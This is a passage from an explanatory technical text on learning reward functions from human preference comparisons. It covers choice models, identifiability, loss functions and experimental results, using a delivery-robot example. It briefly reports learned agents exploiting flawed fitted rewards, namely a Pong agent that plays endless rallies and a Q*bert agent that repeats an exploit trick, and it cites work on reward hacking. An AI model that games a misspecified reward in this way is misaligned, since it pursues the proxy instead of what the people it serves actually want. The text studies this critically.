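Knox and colleagues measured fit by cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual answer. The loss is 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for the partial return model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56 for the actual answer. The regret model describes people's answers better than the partial return model does, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random. When Knox and colleagues added such a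 chance to each model and fitted its size, the losses didn't improve.

Another fitted model gave each part of regret its own weight: 1 for partial return, 0.94 for the value of the last state and −0.53 for the value of the first state. The regret model predicts weights of 1, 1 and −1, while the partial return model predicts 1, 0 and 0. People therefore weighed where a segment led almost as heavily as what happened in it, but gave the value of its starting position only about half the weight the regret model predicts.

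The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary pairs. But it appeared again in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), which used segments generated from random moves in the same game. In two groups that received no special instructions, participants chose the segment with less regret in 69 and 70 per cent of their answers, and the one with higher partial return in 54 and 55 per cent.

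A better description of people also led to better policies when data were scarce. Both models produced near-optimal driving when trained on about 180 or more of the human preferences, but the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. Knox and colleagues also generated artificial preferences in 100 random grid worlds, where each model learned from preferences that fitted it perfectly. With 30 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies in 83 worlds and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000, the figures were 96 and 91.

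*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers an explanation for why algorithms based on partial return have worked so well, even if people judge by regret. An algorithm that assumes answers are based on partial return, when they are in fact based on regret, learns the optimal advantage function, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), and uses it as a reward. This function is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. For the delivery robot, an algorithm that can give each step its own reward would learn 0 for setting out on B and −0.2 for setting out on C. The robot would correctly take B, but it would have learned nothing about the penalty for a rough metre, and the learned rewards could mislead it on another map.

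The regret model also makes the awkward assumption that the judge knows what the best policy could achieve. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between the two that uses a version of the long-run value Q but requires less of the judge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the rewards so far plus the value the person anticipates from the last state onward. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), the judge sees an unfinished piece of reasoning, imagines how it will probably continue, and compares it with the best alternative. The choice of model matters less when people compare complete chatbot answers, because developers usually treat each answer as a single step.

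### Where partial return leaves the policy undetermined

Even if everyone judged segments by partial return, unlimited comparisons might not reveal how to act optimally. Knox and colleagues call a choice model identifiable if every reward function that best fits unlimited comparisons of all pairs of segments of some length has the same optimal policies as the true reward function. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. Regret is never negative and is zero exactly when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments show all the best actions in every state. The proof requires only that people choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal, so it works with or without noise.

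They found three kinds of failure for partial return. One arises when people make no errors. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins some positive amount half the time and loses 10 the other half. A person who compares outcomes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. The risky action is better only if the win is above 10, so error-free answers can't reveal which action is better.

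The same failure can occur even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a building at once for a reward of −10, or take a detour of two equal steps. People who compare single steps prefer a detour step to leaving as long as the step's reward is above −10. They therefore give the same answers whether each step is worth −4, which makes the detour better (−8 in total), or −6, which makes it worse (−12). Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for segments of any fixed length, by making the detour one step longer than the segment.

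Another failure occurs even when answers are noisy. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the difference between two segments of equal length, so the answers stay the same. But it may change the best policy if the task can vary in length. An agent that loses 1 for each move hurries to the goal. If the designer's fitted reward is 2 higher for each move, the agent gains 1 per move and should avoid the goal forever.

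This happened in an early round of human data collection, when both segments in a pair always had the same number of moves before the trip ended. On a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal, the policy learned under partial return scored −12.7 and the one learned under regret scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues corrected the problem by adding pairs in which one segment ended early and fixing the reward after the end of a trip at zero. Fixing the reward at zero assumes that people place no value on the time after a trip, but an owner may want the trip finished so that the robot can start another job.

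The last failure is that answers about one-step segments contain no information about the discount factor γ, because each segment's only reward has a weight of γ⁰ = 1. But the best action can depend on γ. If the robot can deliver one parcel now or two parcels ten steps later, it should wait when γ is 0.99 and deliver at once when γ is 0.9. The designer therefore has to get γ from another source.

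These findings have led some researchers to change how they simulate people. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for its artificial comparisons because comparing shorter segments by partial return doesn't match human judgments.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Designers can also keep their model and try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the delivery game, without trying to change what participants valued. In one experiment, the screen displayed each segment's partial return or regret. In another, groups of ten learned to calculate one of these quantities, practised with feedback and then judged 50 pairs of segments. Other groups of ten had the same training but judged pairs from a spaceship game with different rewards.

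The simplest experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use partial return, the researchers asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage them to use regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The table gives the percentage of answers that match an error-free version of the target model.

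| Change | Partial return: control group | Partial return: influenced group | Regret: control group | Regret: influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Showing people the quantity worked for both models, but calculating it requires the reward function that the designer is trying to learn. Training with a practice game avoids this difficulty. People trained to add up rewards kept doing so in the new game, but training in regret had no such effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained in regret found it harder to concentrate. The control group was also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. Changing the question took almost no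 effort, but it significantly affected only the partial return answers.

People trained in partial return followed the rule without fully accepting it. After training in the delivery game, they rated their agreement with it at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for people trained in regret. Even though the partial-return group followed the rule, the rewards that the algorithm learned from their choices in that game often produced poor driving. The segments came from random moves, and few pairs could show whether the designer had added a constant to the reward for every step. Training people cannot supply that missing information. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which only one segment reached the goal, near-optimal driving became more common.

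### Which rewards produce the same answers

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. If two rewards differ only by such a change, no amount of that kind of data can distinguish them.

One such change, which demonstrations also fail to reveal, adds γh(next state) − h(current state) to each step's reward, for any function h. Researchers call it potential shaping. Along a segment of n steps, most of the added terms cancel:

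Σₜ γᵗ [γh(sₜ₊₁) − h(sₜ)] = γⁿh(sₙ) − h(s₀).

Over a complete trajectory, the total reward changes by −h(s₀). If h is the same at every starting state, every total changes by the same amount, and comparisons between complete trajectories stay the same. These comparisons therefore cannot show how reward is divided among the steps, which is part of the temporal credit assignment problem. Comparisons between fragments (segments of any length) can reveal the change because fragments end in different states.

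Another change, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution, raises the reward for reaching some of an action's possible next states and lowers it for others, while keeping the action's average reward the same. Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The table shows which changes unlimited data of each kind cannot rule out in a known environment with a known discount factor. It omits changes to the rewards for steps that can never occur.

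| Data | Changes that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The full policy of a softmax demonstrator | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments | None |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same h at every starting state |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scaling, and in some environments other changes that keep the order of the step rewards and which of them are zero |
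| Error-free comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same shaping, and scaling |
| Error-free comparisons of gambles over complete trajectories | The same shaping, and scaling |

With unlimited data, noisy comparisons of fragments determine the utility function completely, but error-free comparisons do not. An error-free answer shows only which fragment has the higher utility. When answers are noisy, the designer sees each pair many times and so learns the exact probability of each answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this probability gives the size of the difference in utility. The two equations for the robot's owner had a unique solution for the same reason.

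Knox and colleagues' problem with added constants does not contradict this. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between fragments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty fragment, and these reveal a constant added to every step. A designer who shows only pairs of equal length can't detect that constant.

The table also indicates that comparisons by regret cannot reveal more about the reward than a softmax demonstrator's policy does. Potential shaping changes V\* and Q\* by the same amount in each state, and redistribution changes neither, so regret stays the same under both. These comparisons reveal enough to find the best policy in the environment that people judged, but they may not reveal enough to find it in others. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a kind of data depends on the reward only through Q-values, some reward that fits the data perfectly can be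 arbitrarily wrong for any action whose transition probabilities have changed. This result applies when rewards may depend on the next state. Assuming a linear reward rules out many of the other rewards that fit the data.

For most kinds of data, the remaining ambiguity does no harm if the robot will work where it was taught. Error-free comparisons are the exception because they reveal only how outcomes rank, which is not enough to choose a policy when outcomes are uncertain, as the example with prizes of 9 and 11 shows.

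### If the errors do not follow the model

The extra information in noisy answers depends on an assumption about people's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues warn that their results for noisy comparisons rely heavily on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call such reliance "an undesirable crutch". The objection is correct in principle, but how much it matters in practice depends on how people's errors differ from those the model assumes.

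Suppose the owner's errors are normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, and the difference between the errors for two routes has a standard deviation of 1. She then chooses B over A with probability 0.726 and B over C with probability 0.579. A designer who assumes the Bradley–Terry model will calculate m = 0.65 and p = 1.61. Both weights are about 1.6 times too large, but their ratio, which determines the best route, is 0.401, almost exactly right.

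*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to simulated data with normal errors. The estimate of one item's individual merit was off by more than 0.16, but the estimates of the weights on measured features remained unbiased.

Other kinds of error distort the estimate more. Suppose the owner always knows which route she prefers but presses the wrong button one time in five. She chooses B over A and B over C with the same probability, 0.8. Both log-odds are 1.386, so the designer calculates that c is 1/3. The answer would be 1/3 for any true value between 0.25 and 0.5, because her error rate does not depend on how much she prefers B. On a new map, the robot would cross 2.75 more rough metres for one more parcel. If c is actually 0.4, she would rather it didn't, because crossing those metres is as bad for her as losing 1.1 parcels.

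A third question can expose this mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of B over A must equal the log-odds of B over C plus those of C over A. At c = 0.4, this holds for an owner who follows the model, since 0.6 = 0.2 + 0.4. It fails for the owner who presses the wrong button, because the log-odds of B over A are 1.386 and the sum is 2.773. With normal errors, the two sides are 0.973 and 0.963. The designer would probably never notice that difference, but the estimate of c is good in that case anyway.

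A wrong model can still pass the check. Imagine an owner who responds only to rank, with log-odds of 1 between neighbouring routes and 2 between the best and worst. Her log-odds add up, but the designer will calculate c = 0.375 for every true value between 1/3 and 0.5. Only comparisons with additional routes could reveal the error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) studies the general problem, including when a Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities.

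One response is to avoid assuming a particular curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that assuming the wrong link between utility and choice probabilities can bias the inferred rewards and lead to bad policies. His methods leave the link unrestricted and learn a policy directly, without identifying a reward function. This suits a designer who needs only a policy, but learning c still requires an assumption that fixes its value.

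Most of these errors leave the order of the routes unchanged. If the owner chooses the better route more than half the time, the majority answers to the three questions place c between 1/3 and 0.5, whatever the shape of the noise. That range is precise enough for the original map, because B is the best route throughout it. The designer needs a more exact value only for a map where the best route changes within that range, and should then check that the noise model fits before relying on a figure such as 0.4.

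Questions about gambles can provide that value without relying on errors. The designer offers the owner route C for certain, or a gamble that gives B with probability q and A otherwise. She is indifferent when 1 = q(2 − 2c) + (1 − q)(3 − 6c). If her c is 0.4, this happens at q = 2/3, and the designer can put that q into the equation to recover c. This method replaces the assumption about errors with the assumption that she values a gamble at its expected utility, which people do not always do.

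## Fitting a single utility function

To fit a utility function, the designer uses the choice model in reverse and searches for the function that best accounts for the person's answers. The search returns one function, and the robot then acts as if it were the true one.

### The training loop

Wirth and colleagues describe a general procedure that most utility-based algorithms follow:

1. Run the current policy to produce some trajectories.
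2. Ask the person to compare pairs of them.
3. Fit a utility function to all the answers so far.
4. Improve the policy so that its trajectories have higher fitted utility.
5. Return to the first step.

If the utility function scores single steps, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can carry out the fourth step, using the fitted utility as the reward. The loop repeats because a person can judge only behaviour she has seen. If the delivery robot begins by driving only routes A and C, its owner has no chance to choose B.

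The fitted function changes each round, so an old policy may be better than the latest one. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rescores all earlier policies each round and starts the next improvement from the best of them. Other designers go through the loop only once, using a fixed set of recordings. This avoids running a half-trained robot, but nobody checks the fitted function on the new behaviour it leads to.

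### Four losses

To fit the function, the designer needs a loss, a number that is high when the function disagrees with the answers. For a linear utility function, each answer contributes through a single quantity, the utility difference

d = w · (ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected)),

where ψ is the list of a trajectory's feature totals. With p for the value of a parcel and m for the cost of a rough metre, "B over A" gives d = 4m − p and "B over C" gives d = p − 2m. The function agrees with an answer when d is positive.

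The obvious loss counts the answers with d at or below zero. It is hard to minimise, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count the same, and it treats a narrow miss and a gross error alike. Designers mostly use continuous losses instead:

| Loss | Cost of one answer |
|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − d) |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−d)) |
| Probit | −ln Φ(d / (σ√2)) |
| Piecewise linear | −d if d is positive, −2d otherwise |

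The logistic loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives an answer the probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the utility of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole set is the product of their probabilities. The negative logarithm of that product is the logistic loss, a sum with one term per answer. The same steps applied to Thurstone's model give the probit loss.

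The hinge loss comes from the ranking support vector machine, a method that searches for weights that give every answer a difference of at least 1. The loss for an answer is the amount by which its difference falls short of 1, or zero if the difference is at least 1.

The piecewise linear loss comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell wanted the expert's policy to have a higher value than every alternative, and they counted a shortfall twice as heavily as a surplus. Wirth shows how to adapt such constraints to preferences, so that w · μ(expert's policy) > w · μ(other policy) becomes w · ψ(preferred) > w · ψ(rejected). The designer can read the totals ψ directly from a recording, without needing the transition probabilities on which the feature expectations μ depend.

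### The two answers about the robot

Suppose the owner has answered twice, choosing B over A and B over C. The maximum-margin fit is the smallest pair of weights, measured by p² + m², that satisfies

4m − p ≥ 1 and p − 2m ≥ 1.

Adding the two inequalities gives 2m ≥ 2, so m is at least 1. The second then gives p ≥ 1 + 2m, so p is at least 3. The weights p = 3 and m = 1 satisfy both conditions exactly, so they are the solution, and c = m/p = 1/3.

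Any c between 0.25 and 0.5 also fits. For example, the weights 10 and 4 have the true ratio of 0.4 and give differences of 6 and 2, so their hinge loss is zero too. The method gives 1/3 because the two differences are equal there, which is also why Ng and Russell's tie-break gave 1/3 for the owner's drive along B, but nothing in her answers supports 1/3 over the other values. If she also says that she prefers C to A, the designer must add the condition 6m − 2p ≥ 1. The solution is then p = 4 and m = 1.5, so c = 0.375.

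The logistic loss has no minimum here. At the true weights, 1 and 0.4, the total loss on the two answers is 1.04. Multiplying both weights by 10 reduces it to 0.13, and multiplying them by 100 reduces it to about two billionths. The longer the fitting program runs, the larger the weights become, and the fitted model eventually predicts that the owner never makes mistakes. The same happens with the probit loss.

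The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large weights, such as (λ/2)(p² + m²). A minimum then exists, but it depends on λ:

| λ | p | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 6.24 | 2.19 | 0.35 |

As λ shrinks, c approaches the maximum-margin value of 1/3. At λ = 1 the penalty is so strong that the fitted function puts C above B, contradicting the owner's second answer. The middle row is close to the truth only by luck. Fixing p at 1 also stops the growth, but the best fit is then c = 0.52, which again puts C above B. When utility differences are this small, the Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent mistakes, so treating one of the two answers as a mistake lowers the likelihood only slightly.

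The piecewise linear loss also needs a limit on the weights, since it keeps falling as positive differences grow. If the designer fixes p at 1 and lets c range from 0 to 1, each increase of 0.1 in c adds 0.4 to the first difference and takes 0.2 from the second, so the loss falls until c reaches 0.5. Beyond that point the second answer is violated and counts double, which cancels the gain on the first. Every c from 0.5 to 1 therefore gives the same minimum loss, but the true value lies outside that range. A large surplus on one answer can offset a violation of another, which cannot happen with the hinge loss when some set of weights satisfies every answer and the penalty on the weights is weak.

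### Contradictory answers

People sometimes contradict themselves. Suppose the owner compares A and B several times and usually but not always chooses B. The table shows the difference in utility that minimises each loss, and the loss from a single answer that contradicts a fitted difference of 5. For the probit loss, σ√2 is 1.

| Loss | B in 3 of 4 answers | B in 99 of 100 | Cost of one answer against a difference of 5 |
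|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Logistic | 1.10 | 4.60 | 5.0 |
| Probit | 0.67 | 2.33 | 15.1 |
| Piecewise linear | As large as the limit allows | As large as the limit allows | 10.0 |

The logistic and probit fits reproduce the observed frequencies, and the contradictory choices keep their weights from growing without bound. The hinge fit depends only on which route was chosen more often. The piecewise linear fit depends on whether the majority exceeds two to one. Below that ratio, it sets the utility difference to zero, as if the owner were indifferent.

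Under the probit loss, the penalty for a wrong answer grows roughly with the square of the difference in utility between the two options, so one slip on an easy pair can distort the whole fit. Under the logistic loss, it grows only in proportion to the difference. Christiano and colleagues limited the penalty further by assuming that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Every answer then has a probability of at least 5 per cent, so no answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss.

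Wirth compared the hinge and logistic losses on chess. Annotators mark positions in published games with symbols ranging from a decisive advantage for White to one for Black, and any two marked positions in the same game yield a preference. He used these preferences to fit the 16 weights in a chess program's evaluation function. The annotators agreed with the program's original, hand-tuned function on 61 to 69 per cent of pairs with neighbouring symbols and on 83 per cent of pairs with the two most extreme ones. Errors therefore became rarer as the difference between positions grew, which is what the logistic model assumes.

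In a tournament with 200 games per pairing, the program with logistic weights clearly beat the one with hinge weights, but the hand-tuned original beat both. When Wirth removed every preference that disagreed with the hand-tuned function, both loss functions recovered it, even from a random tenth of the data. He concludes that noise made the learned weights worse than the hand-tuned ones. Removing those preferences partly guaranteed the result, since all the others agreed with the function he hoped to recover, but the test rules out a lack of data as the cause.

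The choice of positions also mattered. Annotators mostly comment on close, interesting positions, in which neither side is far ahead in pieces. In an earlier experiment with the hinge loss, the fitted weight on a lead in pieces was only 13% of its hand-tuned value. Wirth then created preferences about hopeless positions by removing another piece from the side that was already losing. The weight rose to 34% of its hand-tuned value, and the program played better.

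### Kernels and trees

A weighted sum of features can't represent every preference. If rough ground damages the delivery robot only at high speed, separate weights on roughness and speed can't capture that. The designer could add a feature that combines the two, but would have to know in advance that it was needed. A more flexible function can learn such combinations, but it needs more data. When Wirth replaced his 16 chess features with 650 finer ones, the program played worse.

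A kernel measures how similar two steps are. Wirth uses some of the steps the robot has already taken as reference points and describes any other step by its similarity to them. The utility of a step is a weighted sum of these similarities, so the same losses still apply. On rough ground, the function can now be high for slow steps and low for fast ones. Far from all the reference points, the similarities are close to zero, so the fitted utility is uninformative.

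A tree divides steps into groups with yes-or-no rules, such as "rough ground and faster than walking pace", and gives each group, or leaf, one reward. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, fit such a tree in four stages. They first use the Bradley–Terry model to estimate a return for each trajectory. Second, they set each leaf's reward to an average of the trajectories' returns per step, weighted by how many of the leaf's steps come from each trajectory. If a leaf holds six steps from route A and two from route B, its reward is three quarters of A's return per step plus one quarter of B's. Third, they keep adding whichever rule most reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences. Finally, they remove rules that don't justify their added complexity.

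Bewley and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks in which one aircraft manoeuvres relative to another. The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read in full, and performed broadly as well as neural networks. In such a tree, the robot's owner could easily check a rule that penalises rough ground only at speed, which she could not do by reading the millions of weights in a large network.

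### Deep networks in 2017

Christiano and colleagues added deep networks to the loop and ran its stages at the same time. The policy kept training on the latest predicted rewards while people compared new clips and the predictor updated on their answers. The predictor averaged three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the answers. To prevent the unlimited growth that the logistic loss can cause, they held back some answers from each network and adjusted the penalty on its weights until the loss on the held-back answers was 1.1 to 1.5 times the loss on the others. They also rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread.

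"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. With 700 comparisons per robotics task, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons they did slightly better, perhaps because the fitted reward function also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful.

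Atari games were harder for the agents. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, they learned substantially on most games but often did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the game's own score.

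When the researchers fitted the predictor only to comparisons from the start of training, the results were much worse. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played endless rallies. The early clips had presumably shown many lost points and little skilled attack. New comparisons during training let people rate such behaviour lower.

Later algorithms made the loop more efficient. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes one that stores the agent's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the utility function changes. It also lets the agent explore before the first question, so the person has more varied behaviour to compare. In a benchmark with simulated judges, this algorithm and the 2017 one performed well only when the judges made no errors.

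### Ranked demonstrations in 2019

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, asked whether the query loop was necessary if a designer already had a ranked set of poor demonstrations. Their method, T-REX, fits a utility function to the ranking once, without further queries. The hope is that whatever separates the worst demonstrations from the mediocre ones will also separate the mediocre ones from better behavior.

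For each of eight Atari games, the researchers took 12 complete playthroughs from a partly trained agent and ranked them by score. Twelve playthroughs give only 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network, so for most games they cut out 6,000 pairs of matching snippets and labelled each pair by the ranking of the full playthroughs. Some labels were wrong, because a bad playthrough can contain a good passage. The snippet from the better playthrough never started earlier than the other, which encouraged the network to give higher rewards as a game progressed. The researchers hid the on-screen score, fitted a network with the logistic loss and trained a new agent on its predicted rewards.

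| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, which a method that only imitates the demonstrator could hardly do. Not all of this success came from extrapolation. The functions for Q\*bert and Pong were both fitted only to early play. On Q\*bert, the function predicted the scores of better games poorly, and the agent succeeded by repeating a trick that lured an enemy off the edge of the board. On Pong, the function rewarded long games without a clear winner, much like the endless rallies of 2017.

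The method tolerated some errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, performance held up until about 15 per cent of the pairs were in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari games from video, they agreed with the true scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked demonstrations without a judge, by when the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better, and got mostly comparable results.

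### Results in 2026

Recent work often uses Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, pushes objects or inserts pegs. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on ten of these tasks. The methods learned from fixed recordings of four policies, ranging from poor to good, and from simulated comparisons between segments. The paper's own method fits an advantage function, which scores how good an action is relative to the alternatives, and then imitates whole segments in proportion to their fitted quality.

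With 500 comparisons, this method succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts on average. Preference Transformer, which fits an explicit reward with a more elaborate network, reached 73.5 per cent, and plain imitation of the recordings reached 57.3 per cent. With 50 comparisons, the three figures were about 51, 50 and 46 per cent, so preferences added little. The 2017 robots did well with a similar number of comparisons, but they could try out new behaviour while the person was answering, so these figures can't be used to measure progress since 2017.

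Using human answers instead of simulated ones now seems to lower performance only slightly. Taranovic and colleagues had ten people each make 50 comparisons on two tasks. Their method opened a door in 82 to 86 per cent of attempts, depending on the network, compared with 74 per cent for imitation. On the button-pressing task, however, it beat Preference Transformer by only one or two points, within the margin of error. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 75.5 with human judges and 78.6 with simulated ones across seven sets of recordings. Most of the gap came from a simulated walking robot.

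### Learning without a reward function

A designer who only wants a policy can skip fitting a reward. Some early algorithms did this by asking people to compare trajectories from pairs of policies, then ranking the policies directly from the answers. Wirth and colleagues point out that this takes many answers, because each new pair of policies needs its own comparisons.

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, found a more economical way. Ordinary reinforcement learning turns a reward into long-run values through the equation

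Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and V is its value under the current policy. Rearranging gives

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)].

For a fixed policy, then, Q contains all the information in the reward. Suppose the delivery robot crosses route B's two rough metres before delivering its two parcels. At c = 0.4, the value of the rest of the trip is 1.2 at the start, then 1.6, 2.0, 1.0 and finally 0. Subtracting each value from the one before it gives −0.4, −0.4, 1 and 1, which are the rewards for the four steps.

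The algorithm therefore trains a network for Q alone. It substitutes the expression on the right for the reward in the logistic loss, adjusts Q to fit the answers, improves the policy and repeats. It also needs a penalty on the implied rewards, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons of equal-length segments, and Q could otherwise rise without limit. When each trajectory is a single step, the approach reduces to direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models without a separate reward model.

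Hejna and Sadigh report that their method matched more complex ones that used transformers, while using fewer networks and varying less between runs. It did worse in the comparison by Taranovic and colleagues, where it succeeded in 59.8 per cent of attempts with 500 preferences, barely more than imitation. Contrastive Preference Learning, which fits the policy directly to the answers, reached 67.6 per cent. With 50 preferences, both did worse than imitation. Leaving out the reward cannot fully explain these results, because the method that did best fits an advantage function and has no separate reward either.

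A fitted utility function is especially useful when the environment changes. Suppose the council repaves four of the six rough metres on route A. A designer with a fitted c of 1/3 can recalculate at once. A is now worth 3 − 2c, or 2.33, and B is still worth 1.33, so the robot should switch to A. A designer who has only a policy, or a table of advantages that puts A last, must ask the owner new questions. Wirth and colleagues make the general point that a utility function for single steps doesn't depend on how the environment behaves, whereas long-run values depend on both the environment and a particular policy.

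A reusable function can also score behaviour that nobody has judged. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) fits a reward to simulated preferences, each paired with a reason, on three Meta-World tasks. The fitted reward then scores recordings from a fourth task, picking up and placing an object, and a new policy learns from those scores without any comparisons on that task.

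Inverse Preference Learning retains more information about rewards than methods that keep only a policy, because the designer can still recover each step's reward by subtracting one estimated value from another. This requires knowing or estimating where each action led in the original environment. The recovered reward also combines the errors in both values, which could easily obscure a small reward such as −0.4 for a rough metre.

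## The temporal credit assignment problem

People mostly judge whole behaviours, so a designer who wants a reward for every step has to work out which steps were responsible for a judgement. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, and it is older than learning from preferences. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes Marvin Minsky's remark from 1961 that a vast number of internal decisions lie behind each ultimate success. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) gives the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program learns nothing until the game ends, and the final move alone cannot explain the result.

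The chess program receives a numerical reward, whereas a learner working from preferences receives only comparisons. Wirth points out that a preference carries less information than a reward at every step because it covers the whole trajectory, doesn't show how much better one trajectory is, and holds only relative to the other trajectory. In 2024 Abdelkareem and colleagues still described linking a preference to the states and actions behind it as a general challenge.

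### One answer and four unknown rewards

Suppose the delivery robot loads either groceries or books at the depot. It then drives to a junction and takes either the canal path or the market street. Call loading groceries p, loading books r, taking the canal path q and taking the market street s, and write u(p) for the reward of step p. The owner prefers p then q to r then s. If her utility for a trip is the sum of its rewards, then

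u(p) + u(q) > u(r) + u(s).

Her answer limits the difference between two sums of rewards, but it doesn't show whether p or q was good. Rewards of 3 for p, −1 for q and 0 for the other two steps fit her answer. So do −1 for p and 3 for q, which would mean she dislikes sending groceries but likes the canal path enough to accept sending them.

To get a single estimate, a designer can treat the answer as a difference of 1 and choose the rewards with the smallest sum of squares that produce it. This least-squares fit gives 0.25 each to p and q, and −0.25 each to r and s. The equal split comes from the method, since the owner has revealed nothing about the separate steps.

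A second answer can help. If she also prefers p then s to r then q, then

u(p) + u(s) > u(r) + u(q).

When the designer adds the two inequalities, u(q) and u(s) cancel, leaving 2u(p) > 2u(r), so loading groceries is worth more to her than loading books. The least-squares fit now gives 0.5 to p, −0.5 to r and 0 to both streets. She may still care which street the robot takes, since her answers require only that u(p) and u(r) differ by more than u(q) and u(s) do.

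Comparing trips of this kind can't show whether p is worth more than q. Every trip has one load and one street, so adding 5 to the rewards for both loads raises every total by 5 and doesn't change any of the answers. To compare p with q, the designer would have to show other kinds of trips, such as one where the robot loads groceries but doesn't drive and one where it drives the canal path empty.

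For longer trajectories, let x(τ) be the list of how many times each step occurs in τ, and u the list of rewards. A preference for τ₁ over τ₂ then means that

u · (x(τ₁) − x(τ₂)) > 0.

Any step that occurs equally often in both trajectories cancels out of the comparison. With S states and A actions, there are S × A unknown rewards, and each preference between two trajectories provides one inequality.

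The earlier calculations of c avoided most of this difficulty by assuming that every delivery has the same value and every rough metre the same penalty. Without that assumption, the deliveries and rough metres on routes A, B and C would have 14 separate rewards. Route B has four of these steps and route A has nine, so a least-squares fit to "B over A" would give 1/13 to each step on B and −1/13 to each step on A, rewarding the robot for B's rough metres and penalising it for A's deliveries. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), which estimates how much each step mattered, warns that reward functions with misplaced credit do not generalise beyond the preferences used to fit them.

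### What the utility function scores

Wirth and colleagues distinguish three kinds of utility function, which deal with credit assignment in different ways. A value-based utility scores a state by how well the task is expected to go from there, and the designer fits it to preferences between states. This leaves credit assignment to the person giving the preferences, who has to foresee what will follow from each state. The robot then only has to choose the action whose next state has the highest expected score.

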